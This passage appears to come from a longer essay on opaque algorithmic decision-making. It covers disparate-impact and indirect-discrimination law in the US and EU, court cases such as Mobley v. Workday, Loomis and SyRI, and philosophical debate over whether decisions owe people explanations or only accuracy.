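American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is intentional discrimination, from disparate impact. A model has no intentions, so a claim of disparate treatment has to concern the people who built or used it. An employer that enters sex as a feature intentionally treats men and women differently, whatever its motive. But American courts generally don't infer intent just because an employer knows its software rejects more women. An opaque model makes intent harder to prove, because a prejudiced employer can rely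 on proxies that nobody has identified.

Disparate impact requires no intent. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and in 1991 Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. A case has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and a business necessity.
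3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparity.

The applicant can complete the first step without knowing how the model works if she has figures on whom it selects. Title VII normally requires her to identify the specific practice that caused the harm. But if she shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. That exception suits a model with hundreds of interacting features.

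A challenge to a strange rule fails at the first step if the rule burdens no protected group. The approval rates in the earlier example give the invented lender's credit history rule an impact ratio of 0.67 for immigrants, and its rule about applying before noon a ratio of 0.94. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at 0.8, the lender would have to defend its sensible credit history rule but not its absurd noon rule.

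### When prediction counts as a business need

Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. The company lost in court because it had never shown that these requirements were related to job performance. An employer that uses machine learning will usually have such evidence, because the algorithm selects whatever predicted the outcome in past cases.

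Guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978 generally treated a selection test as related to job performance if the correlation between them was statistically significant at the 5% level. Suppose the invented employer whose model prefers jazz fans has records of 2,000 employees instead of 200, in the same proportions. The correlation between liking jazz and doing well would be about 0.12, and chance would almost never produce that in a group so large. The model would select 80% of group X and 20% of group Y, although musical taste predicted nothing within either group. The employer would have a statistically valid test that only sorted people by group. (The guidelines did promise closer scrutiny when a large study finds a weak correlation and the adverse impact is large, so the employer might still lose.)

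In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst expected the business necessity defence to succeed often. If a model accurately predicts an outcome that is a legitimate concern for the employer, a court will probably accept the model even if it reproduces existing inequality. They didn't welcome this. Their analysis suggests that an applicant's best chance is to challenge the choice of outcome or the data, for example by showing that the model learned to predict the ratings of prejudiced managers.

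Kim objected in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that it is circular to ask whether a model built from correlations correlates with performance. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful, and that flaws in the data didn't produce the result. Grimmelmann and Westreich would go further, with a presumption against unexplained correlations.

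Both proposals still allow plausible stories, like the analytics officer's about Firefox. The data part of Kim's test is firmer, because an employer can check whether its records are skewed even if it can't explain a correlation.

### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law prohibits a similar wrong under the name of indirect discrimination, but it divides the work between the parties differently.

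| Question | Title VII | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| What must the claimant show first? | A disparity and the practice that caused it | A particular disadvantage for a protected group |
| How can the employer defend its rule? | It is job-related and a business necessity | It is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| Who has to deal with alternatives? | The claimant | The employer, as part of showing that the rule is necessary |

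Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022) find in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* that European claimants can make an initial case more easily because EU law, unlike American law, does not require them to identify the offending rule. They also find that the business necessity argument favours employers in American courts, while the EU's Court of Justice weighs it more evenly. But the European cases mostly concern equal pay for men and women, and few concern race.

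The Court of Justice ruled on an opaque pay system in 1989. Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, paid supplements for qualities such as flexibility, and its male workers earned about 7% more on average than its female workers. The workers couldn't tell how the company had applied its criteria. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. An employer that can't explain how its model ranks people could face the same burden of proof.

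A rejected job applicant may have no averages to cite. In 2012 the court ruled on the case of Galina Meister, whom a German company had twice rejected for a software developer job without an interview. It held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or on what criteria, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination.

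### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which declares it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts" and directs agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal employment regulator, had already withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025, and that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025.

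Regulation B, which governs the refusal letters American lenders send, had recognised an "effects test" for discrimination since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July 2026. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the new text expressly states that the Act doesn't provide for disparate impact liability. The bureau had already told Congress that it was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, which an opaque model is unlikely to supply. The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate impact enforcement in August, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

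But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII still contains the three steps, and rejected job applicants can still sue under it. In 2015 the Supreme Court also accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

The law on other loans is less certain. Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but its text doesn't mention disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* calls it unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau's reading. Courts don't have to defer to that reading, because in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

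Opponents have also challenged the rule itself. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a suit against it on 29 October, which Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It is the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

States can preserve disparate-impact doctrine in their own law, as New York and New Jersey have recently done (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

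Private lawsuits are a poor substitute for federal supervision of opaque models, because a refused applicant has to first suspect discrimination and then persuade a court to order disclosure of the evidence. A bank supervisor can examine a lender's records before anyone complains.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American case shows how long it can take to decide whether an opaque decision is unlawful. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's platform and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday denies his allegations, and no court has found that its tools discriminate. The rulings so far concern who can sue, on what grounds and with what evidence.

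In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would support a claim. Her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) let him proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under federal discrimination laws, the term "employer" includes "any agent" of an employer. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others, which is a traditional part of an employer's job. By contrast, a company that makes a spreadsheet isn't an employer's agent just because the employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty.

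At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells software that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling its customers. The employers would lack intent because they wouldn't know about the screening. If the vendor weren't liable as an agent, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

An unreadable model complicates this theory, because an agent normally works under someone's control and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies that employers keep enough control if they can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. Chang also argues that the theory will survive the federal retreat, because it depends on the statute and the common law of agency, not the EEOC's guidance.

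Lin let the disparate impact claims proceed too. Mobley was rejected every time he applied, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after submitting his application. Lin compared these rejections to one employer turning down more than a hundred qualified applicants like him.

That comparison is generous. If each application had a 2% chance of success, about 13% of people who sent 100 would get nothing. Since all the applications came from one person, they can't show whether his race, his age or something else in his CV caused the rejections. The allegations were enough to start a case, but proving them will take data about other applicants.

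Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had argued only that Workday was aware of its tools' effects. Mobley may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges.

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed other people to join the age claim, in its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*. The group consists of people aged 40 and over who have applied since 24 September 2020 and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. It excludes people rejected only on criteria that the employer chose. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected using its software in that period, but Lin called this a rough estimate that ignored the limits on who could join.

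Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that the applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that whether the system disadvantages people over forty is one question for the whole group. Creel and Hellman worried about many employers relying on the same software, but that concentration also gives applicants a single company to sue. Certification at this stage only lets the court notify potential members, and Workday can later argue that their cases are too different to be heard together.

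Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeal courts elsewhere have taken that view, but HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected it in March 2026. She refused Workday an immediate appeal in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. HR Dive also reports that in June she allowed claims under California law and a disability claim based on proxies such as medical leave.

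The applicants have had less success in getting evidence. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes a May 2026 ruling on Workday's tests of its own software for bias. The magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protected the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet didn't waive the privilege. A few weeks later, Workday told HR Dive that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, but the applicants can't use the privileged data to check this.

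The magistrate judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because the applicants hadn't shown that Workday controlled it. Some of the employers the applicants approached had told them to ask Workday. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) reports that the court looked again in July at whether Workday possessed the data, which is stored on its servers, and decided that it did not. The applicants may therefore have to collect the records from each employer separately.

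According to Strydom, the court will hear the applicants' request to turn the case into a full class action on 9 March 2027. By then, more than four years after Mobley sued, the court will still not have considered whether the software predicts anything employers need.

### Secret scores in American courts

Public bodies have duties that most private firms lack. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a US state can't deprive people of liberty or property without due process. How much procedure the state owes depends on what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much another safeguard would reduce that risk, and what the safeguard would cost.

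*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, the risk score whose error rates ProPublica criticised. Prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the trial judge mentioned the score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret, that it described groups rather than him, and that it improperly took his sex into account.

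The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts about himself that went into the score, and that the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the scores to carry warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups, and that they may overstate the risk of minority defendants, according to some studies.

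A judge who reads these warnings learns that a score may be wrong but gets no help in finding out whether it is wrong about this defendant. Checking the inputs would reveal an arrest recorded by mistake, but not a badly chosen weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

Teachers in Houston had more success in court in 2017. Their school district rated them with EVAAS, a commercial system that estimates how much each teacher has improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The vendor kept its formula and code secret, even from the district. A federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, which could be wrong for reasons ranging from a typing mistake to a fault in the code. The district also wouldn't promptly correct a known error,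 because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

The judge sent the due process claim to trial. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use, because the constitutional test for rationality allows governments to use crude measures. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers couldn't verify, so the court never issued a final judgment on due process.

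The role of the score explains the two outcomes better than the stakes do, since prison is worse than losing a job. The Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several, while a teacher could lose her job because of a low EVAAS score alone. So it matters whether judges actually treat a high risk score as a minor factor, and the Wisconsin court largely assumed they would.

Neither court decided what happens when people still can't check a decision after disclosure. Like COMPAS, EVAAS used conventional statistics, so experts could probably have checked it if the vendor had published everything. The teachers objected to secrecy and the errors it could hide. Publishing an unreadable neural network would have ended the secrecy, but the teachers still couldn't have checked their scores.

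### SyRI and the European duty to give reasons

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from tax, benefits, housing and other agencies and to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret and didn't automatically tell people that SyRI had flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

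The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the law didn't provide enough transparency for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, so the court saw a risk of bias against poorer people and migrants, though it didn't find that the system had discriminated. The parties disagreed about whether SyRI could learn from data, and the court couldn't settle this because the government hadn't disclosed the model. Such uncertainty counted against the state here, unlike in the Wisconsin case, where it counted against the defendant.

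Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also places a general duty on EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions, and the Court of Justice applies a similar principle to national authorities when they implement EU law. The reasons must be good enough for the person affected to decide whether to go to court and for the court to review the decision, and a score alone would not be enough for either.

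In 2022 the Court of Justice applied this concern to inscrutable programs. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged an EU directive under which governments screen airline passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. The court upheld the directive but ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights without human involvement. One of its objections would apply even if the program were published: it might be impossible to understand why the program had flagged someone, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court.

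The ruling is narrow. The directive requires authorities to set their criteria in advance, and a model that stops learning before deployment doesn't change its own criteria. But the court's concern about remedies applies equally to a fixed neural network if nobody can say why it flagged a particular traveller. An authority using such a network would be legally safer if an official investigated each flagged case and based a written decision on the findings, because a judge could then review the official's reasons without understanding the model.

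## Does a justified decision need reasons, or only accuracy?

A judge can review an official's written reasons without understanding the model behind them, but that doesn't settle whether a decision needs reasons at all. Suppose one lender explains every refusal and decides 80% of applications correctly. Another uses a model nobody can interpret and decides 85% correctly. An applicant who cared only about getting a correct decision would choose the second lender. Philosophers disagree about whether a lender also owes her an explanation.

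### Reasons for the person affected

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that she would. The argument starts from an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to influence the rules one lives under, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account when they get something wrong. It then needs three premises, which follow T. M. Scanlon's account of rights:

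1. The interest is important and under threat, because people can't realistically avoid the institutions that judge them, and those institutions have more power and knowledge than they do.
2. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives.
3. Explanations cost little enough that nobody could reasonably reject a duty to provide them.

Someone might doubt the second premise because an audit can uncover unfairness without explaining anything to the people affected. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most people with the same evidence wouldn't have known they had a case, because the employer hadn't explained why it thought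 the test mattered.

Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to state the rule and the main reasons for it, and to tell people what generally causes the relevant outcome. The refused applicant would then learn what helps borrowers repay, which may differ from what raises the model's score.

The third premise is the hardest to defend, because an explanation has to be true, usable and cheap at the same time. Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rule, plus free access to experts who can help people use it, as caseworkers do for people claiming benefits. Australia's "Robodebt" system shows how useful a general description can be. The system looked for overpaid benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. A woman who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including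 those when she was rightly claiming benefits. Knowing the method would let her see why her debt notice was wrong.

However, Robodebt's rule was simple. To explain complex models, Vredenburgh relies on simplified copies and considers them cheap and accurate enough in most cases. The experiments with LIME and SHAP give less reason for confidence, and Vredenburgh accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful. When no adequate explanation is possible, the right to explanation would rule out opaque procedures that impose serious harms or distribute things people are entitled to, but would allow rougher explanations for other benefits. Vredenburgh counts credit as an entitlement in American law, though lenders would presumably disagree.

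Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that, in most cases, people have no right to most kinds of explanation.

### Reasons for the public

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that decision-makers owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. Good results aren't normally enough to make power over other people permissible. Those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and have the authority to use it, which Lazar thinks comes from the people who authorise them. People can't meaningfully authorise or limit power they can't check. A reasonably competent citizen must therefore be able to find out whether these conditions are met, which requires an explanation when the power is exercised through software.

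Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer choose 1,000 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of their names. A constable who orders a passer-by to pick up litter can't show that he has authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any.

If this argument works, greater accuracy can't replace explanation, just as people with a wise dictator still have reason to want a democracy. But it requires less than Vredenburgh's argument does. An explanation of the whole system can be enough, and where secrecy matters, the public's representatives can receive it instead of the public.

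The argument applies less clearly to private firms. Lazar distinguishes bodies that act in the public's name from companies that operate with its permission, and allows that the full procedural standards may not bind companies. The argument is therefore strong against Robodebt but fairly weak against the invented lender.

Müller interprets the applicant's "why?" as a request for justification, and holds that people can't justify a result if they don't know how it came about. Müller thinks the people who use the model should be able to explain the decisions they base on it, but doesn't expect the model to explain its own reasoning.

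To define opacity, Müller borrows from the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who call a process opaque to someone who can't survey all the steps of its justification. But Durán and Formanek don't think this kind of opacity prevents people from being justified in trusting a result.

### The argument from reliability

Durán and Formanek draw on reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see even if they don't know how eyes work. Durán and Formanek apply this theory to computer simulations. Scientists may trust a simulation they can't follow if they have good evidence that it is reliable, such as tests against known results and a history of success. By the same reasoning, a lender that has shown its model to be reliable wouldn't need to know how the model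 produces a score.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already accepts treatments that work even when nobody can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, while some treatments with convincing theories behind them turned out to be useless or harmful. A patient would sensibly choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors understand.

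The pneumonia model was accurate but dangerous for asthmatic patients, so it may look like a counterexample. A defender of reliability can reply that nobody had tested it as a guide to who needed care, so it was unreliable for the hospital's intended use.

Lazar replies that medicine is a special case. Trials can check whether a treatment works, and patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests broadly align with theirs. A lender doesn't find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid, and it may profit from an approval threshold that is bad for them.

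The first of these differences is partly a matter of cost. The lender now refuses applicants with a stable income and a short credit history, but it could approve a random 100 of them. If 65 repaid, its 50% estimate of their repayment rate would almost certainly be too low, because at a true rate of 50%, 65 or more would repay in fewer than one in 500 such trials. No explanation of the model could reveal this. The conflict of interest is harder to remove, because the lender would pay for the trial and decide whether to publish the results.

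### Reliable at predicting what?

People often don't agree on what a decision model should predict, whereas nearly everyone agrees that a painkiller should relieve pain. The hospital model, for example, reliably predicted cost, but the hospital needed to know who was ill.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, mentions the grades calculated for many British pupils in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. The calculation included each school's expected performance, so pupils at weaker schools got lower grades. Suppose one pupil in fifty at such a school normally earns the top grade. A model that never awards it there will make the correct decision about that grade for 98% of pupils, but it will deny the grade to every pupil who deserves it.

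A better model might recognise that pupil, but people would still disagree about whether a grade should represent what she would probably have scored or what she has shown she can do. Testing the grades for accuracy can't settle that disagreement, and in 2020 there were no exam results to test them against.

Someone therefore has to defend with reasons the target, the threshold, and the kinds of evidence the model may use. That doesn't require explaining every step between the evidence and the score. If people accept what the lender is trying to predict, what information it uses, and how it acts on the prediction, reliability seems a good enough reason to trust the calculation in between.

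Taylor also moves away from explaining individual results. People want explanations partly to learn the reasons for a decision, and Taylor thinks those reasons may be impossible to extract from opaque systems. Taylor proposes judging the systems by their outcomes instead, including unfairness and wider social harm. This would serve some of the purposes Taylor lists for explanations better than others. Figures on outcomes can show that a lender refuses too many immigrants, but they don't help an immigrant who was refused work out what to do next.

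### Whether to ask more of machines than of people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that critics hold machines to a standard no human meets. A loan officer may form an opinion within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then sincerely believe the decision was about income. People often don't know their own motives, and they invent reasons afterwards without realising it. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people worry more about algorithms than about human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

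Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think machines should give the same kind of explanation that people do. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". For example, it is usually more helpful to say that a chess computer moved its knight because it wanted to win and "believed" this was the best move than to describe the move in terms of electric currents or lines of code. Officials explain their decisions in similar terms, and nobody expects them to describe their brain activity.

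Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the argument to two premises:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If it is, then people are mistaken to think that opaque AI should be more transparent.

Hill is right to reject the second premise. An inspector can tell a restaurant to clean its kitchen even if another restaurant's kitchen is just as dirty. Evidence that loan officers don't know their own reasons could equally support supervising them more closely.

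Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for asking more of machines. Their main example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In Dennett's terms, the flight software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. But investigators most needed to know that the software relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed, and this explanation leaves that out.

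They argue that decisions with serious consequences should be as transparent as they can be made at a reasonable cost. Engineers can often describe the design of an algorithm far better than anyone can describe a brain. They can also change the algorithm, which makes them more responsible for what it does than they are for other people's decisions.

The Boeing example shows that someone must be able to examine the design, but an applicant could do very little with the lender's code. Feasibility is also a weak argument for explaining individual scores, because an engineer can print every number in a neural network without making its decisions any easier to understand. It better supports disclosing design choices and test results. An article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, recommends keeping the existing human standard for people affected by a decision. An agency would then have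 to answer questions in ordinary language and stay responsible for its decisions, however it reached them.

Machines can also make decisions on a larger scale than people, regardless of which are harder to understand. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to use a different definition of fairness. No single judge or loan officer has that much influence.

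The other concerns what a duty to give reasons does to the person who has it. Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, identify four purposes of reason-giving in law:

- It leads to better and fairer decisions.
- It helps people exercise their rights to due process.
- It respects the autonomy of both the person deciding and the person affected.
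- It strengthens the decision-maker's authority.

The first purpose relies on the "show your work" effect that Strandburg described in officials. A model computes its output the same way whether or not another program will explain it later. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude that machine explanations serve only the fourth purpose well. This worries them because a persuasive explanation can strengthen authority that nobody should accept. But having to explain a model's decisions could still make the people who build the model and choose to use it more careful.

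### Explanations that are short and predictive

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, later set out what an explanation needs to help people assess a decision. The explanation should be brief and let them predict what the system will do in other cases, but it needn't describe the actual calculation. When a council limits the height of new buildings, residents want to know its two or three main considerations, and they can judge those without knowing how each councillor's brain produced a vote.

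Zerilli thinks the explanation of the husky model passes this test. "There was snow in the picture, so it must be a wolf" is short, lets people predict the model's other mistakes, and is enough to show that the classification was unjustified. He accepts that people need to know more when a system malfunctions, or when it relies on a correlation nobody can make sense of, such as the rule about applying before noon.

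Requiring an explanation to predict decisions is a real improvement on asking whether it sounds reasonable, but it matters how accurate the predictions must be. Suppose both invented lenders say, "We approve people with a long credit history and refuse everyone else." If all four kinds of applicant are equally common, this correctly predicts every decision by the second lender and 75% of those by the first. That 75% may seem to meet Zerilli's standard of accuracy "significantly better than chance", but predicting that the first lender would refuse everybody would also be right 75% of the time. An explanation should at least be more accurate than that blanket prediction.

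An explanation can also predict a model's scores well while citing a factor the model doesn't use. Zerilli considers a model that uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation that cites race instead. Zerilli calls the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores well. It would help a researcher looking for disparities, but a defendant who read it might wrongly accuse the developer of using race directly.

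### Whether an explanation can support blame

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that this kind of mistake undermines post hoc explanations in general. They imagine a prisoner who asks a court clerk why the judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that he was denied parole because he didn't have one, though the judge may never have thought about diplomas. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt, that would have fitted the decisions equally well.

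The explanation is a poor guide to action, since earning the diploma might not help. Babic and Cohen add that it can't support blame or resentment. Following the philosopher P. F. Strawson, they hold that blame and resentment are responses to the goodwill, indifference or contempt that people show one another. A doctor who orders unnecessary tests to make money deserves blame even if one of them happens to find a tumour. To know what attitude someone has shown, we need to know their actual reasons, which post hoc explanations don't reliably give.

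The clerk analogy fits some explanation methods better than others. The clerk sees only the decisions the judge happened to make, whereas a program can change one fact and run the model again. If the decision changes, the explanation that this fact made a difference is true. Babic and Cohen's argument is strongest against approximations such as LIME and against letters that present one of several factors as the reason.

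The main reply is that people are entitled to good reasons, which needn't be the ones that moved the decision-maker. Babic and Cohen discuss two versions of this reply. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that a bank can justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score. Mathilde Cohen, writing about human decision-makers, argues that the law rarely requires officials to report their true motives. Appeal courts, for example, review a trial judge's stated reasons without investigating the judge's actual motives.

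Babic and Cohen respond with the example of a judge who gives harsher sentences to Black defendants and always cites their lack of remorse. Each sentence may look justified, but the judge never applies the same reason to white defendants. They also argue that courts tolerate uncertainty about motives only because judges can't fully know their own minds. With a readable model, anyone can check which factors produced the result, so courts don't need to accept that uncertainty.

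This answers the reply as far as it concerns individual letters. A legitimate reason can show that a refusal was acceptable only if the lender would apply it to other people too. If the lender refuses one applicant for her short history and approves another whose application is the same, the reason in her letter can't fully explain the refusal. A stricter version of the reply might still work, if giving a reason commits the lender to treating similar applicants the same way. But a lender with an unreadable model would struggle to keep that commitment.

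It is also doubtful that a model can show anyone contempt, which weakens the argument about blame. Babic and Cohen rely on earlier work by Babic and Zoë Johnson King, who argue that algorithms can be proper targets of resentment. Anyone who disagrees will resent the people responsible for the model instead, and evidence about those people comes from sources other than explanations of the model. For example, an email in which a manager dismisses a known bias against women is a good reason to blame the manager, whatever the explanation software reports.

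Babic and Cohen don't want to require readable models everywhere, since some of these would be less accurate. They tentatively support banning opaque models where democratic freedoms or procedural justice are at stake.

### Judging one person by what others did

Some people would object to the lender's decision even if the model were readable, accurate and honestly explained. The applicant has never defaulted on a loan, but the lender refuses her because half of the past borrowers who resembled her did. She may feel that their behaviour has nothing to do with her. Eric Loomis similarly complained that his COMPAS score described groups and not him.

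A well-known puzzle in legal philosophy illustrates the objection. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 bought tickets. The organiser sues one spectator for the price of admission, with no evidence except these numbers. The chance that the spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet most people think the spectator should win. If the numbers were enough, the organiser could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

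The usual reply, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer has developed at length, is that all prediction generalises. A loan officer who has known an applicant for years may trust her because she has always kept her promises, but her record is evidence about a future loan only because people who have kept their promises usually go on doing so. Adding more information doesn't avoid generalising either. In the earlier example, rent records moved some applicants from a group in which 50% repay to one in which 80% do, but they were still judged as members of a group, though a more informative one.

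The reply is convincing against anyone who wants predictions without generalisation, but it doesn't show that every accurate generalisation is acceptable. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson argues that treating people as individuals means giving proper weight to what they have made of their own lives and respecting their ability to choose. On that view, a score based on the applicant's own payments treats her more as an individual than one based on her neighbours' defaults, even if both predict equally well. A lender can act on this by looking for evidence about her own conduct before relying on other people's.

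It also matters what the decision implies about the person. A lender can refuse someone a loan because of a 50% risk of default without claiming that she has done anything wrong or would be to blame if she defaulted, but a benefits agency that stops her payments for fraud is accusing her. Suppose the agency's model flags 100 people, 90 of whom have committed fraud. If the agency penalises all 100 because of their scores, it punishes ten innocent people without any evidence about what they did. It could much more easily defend using the same scores to decide whose files to check first.
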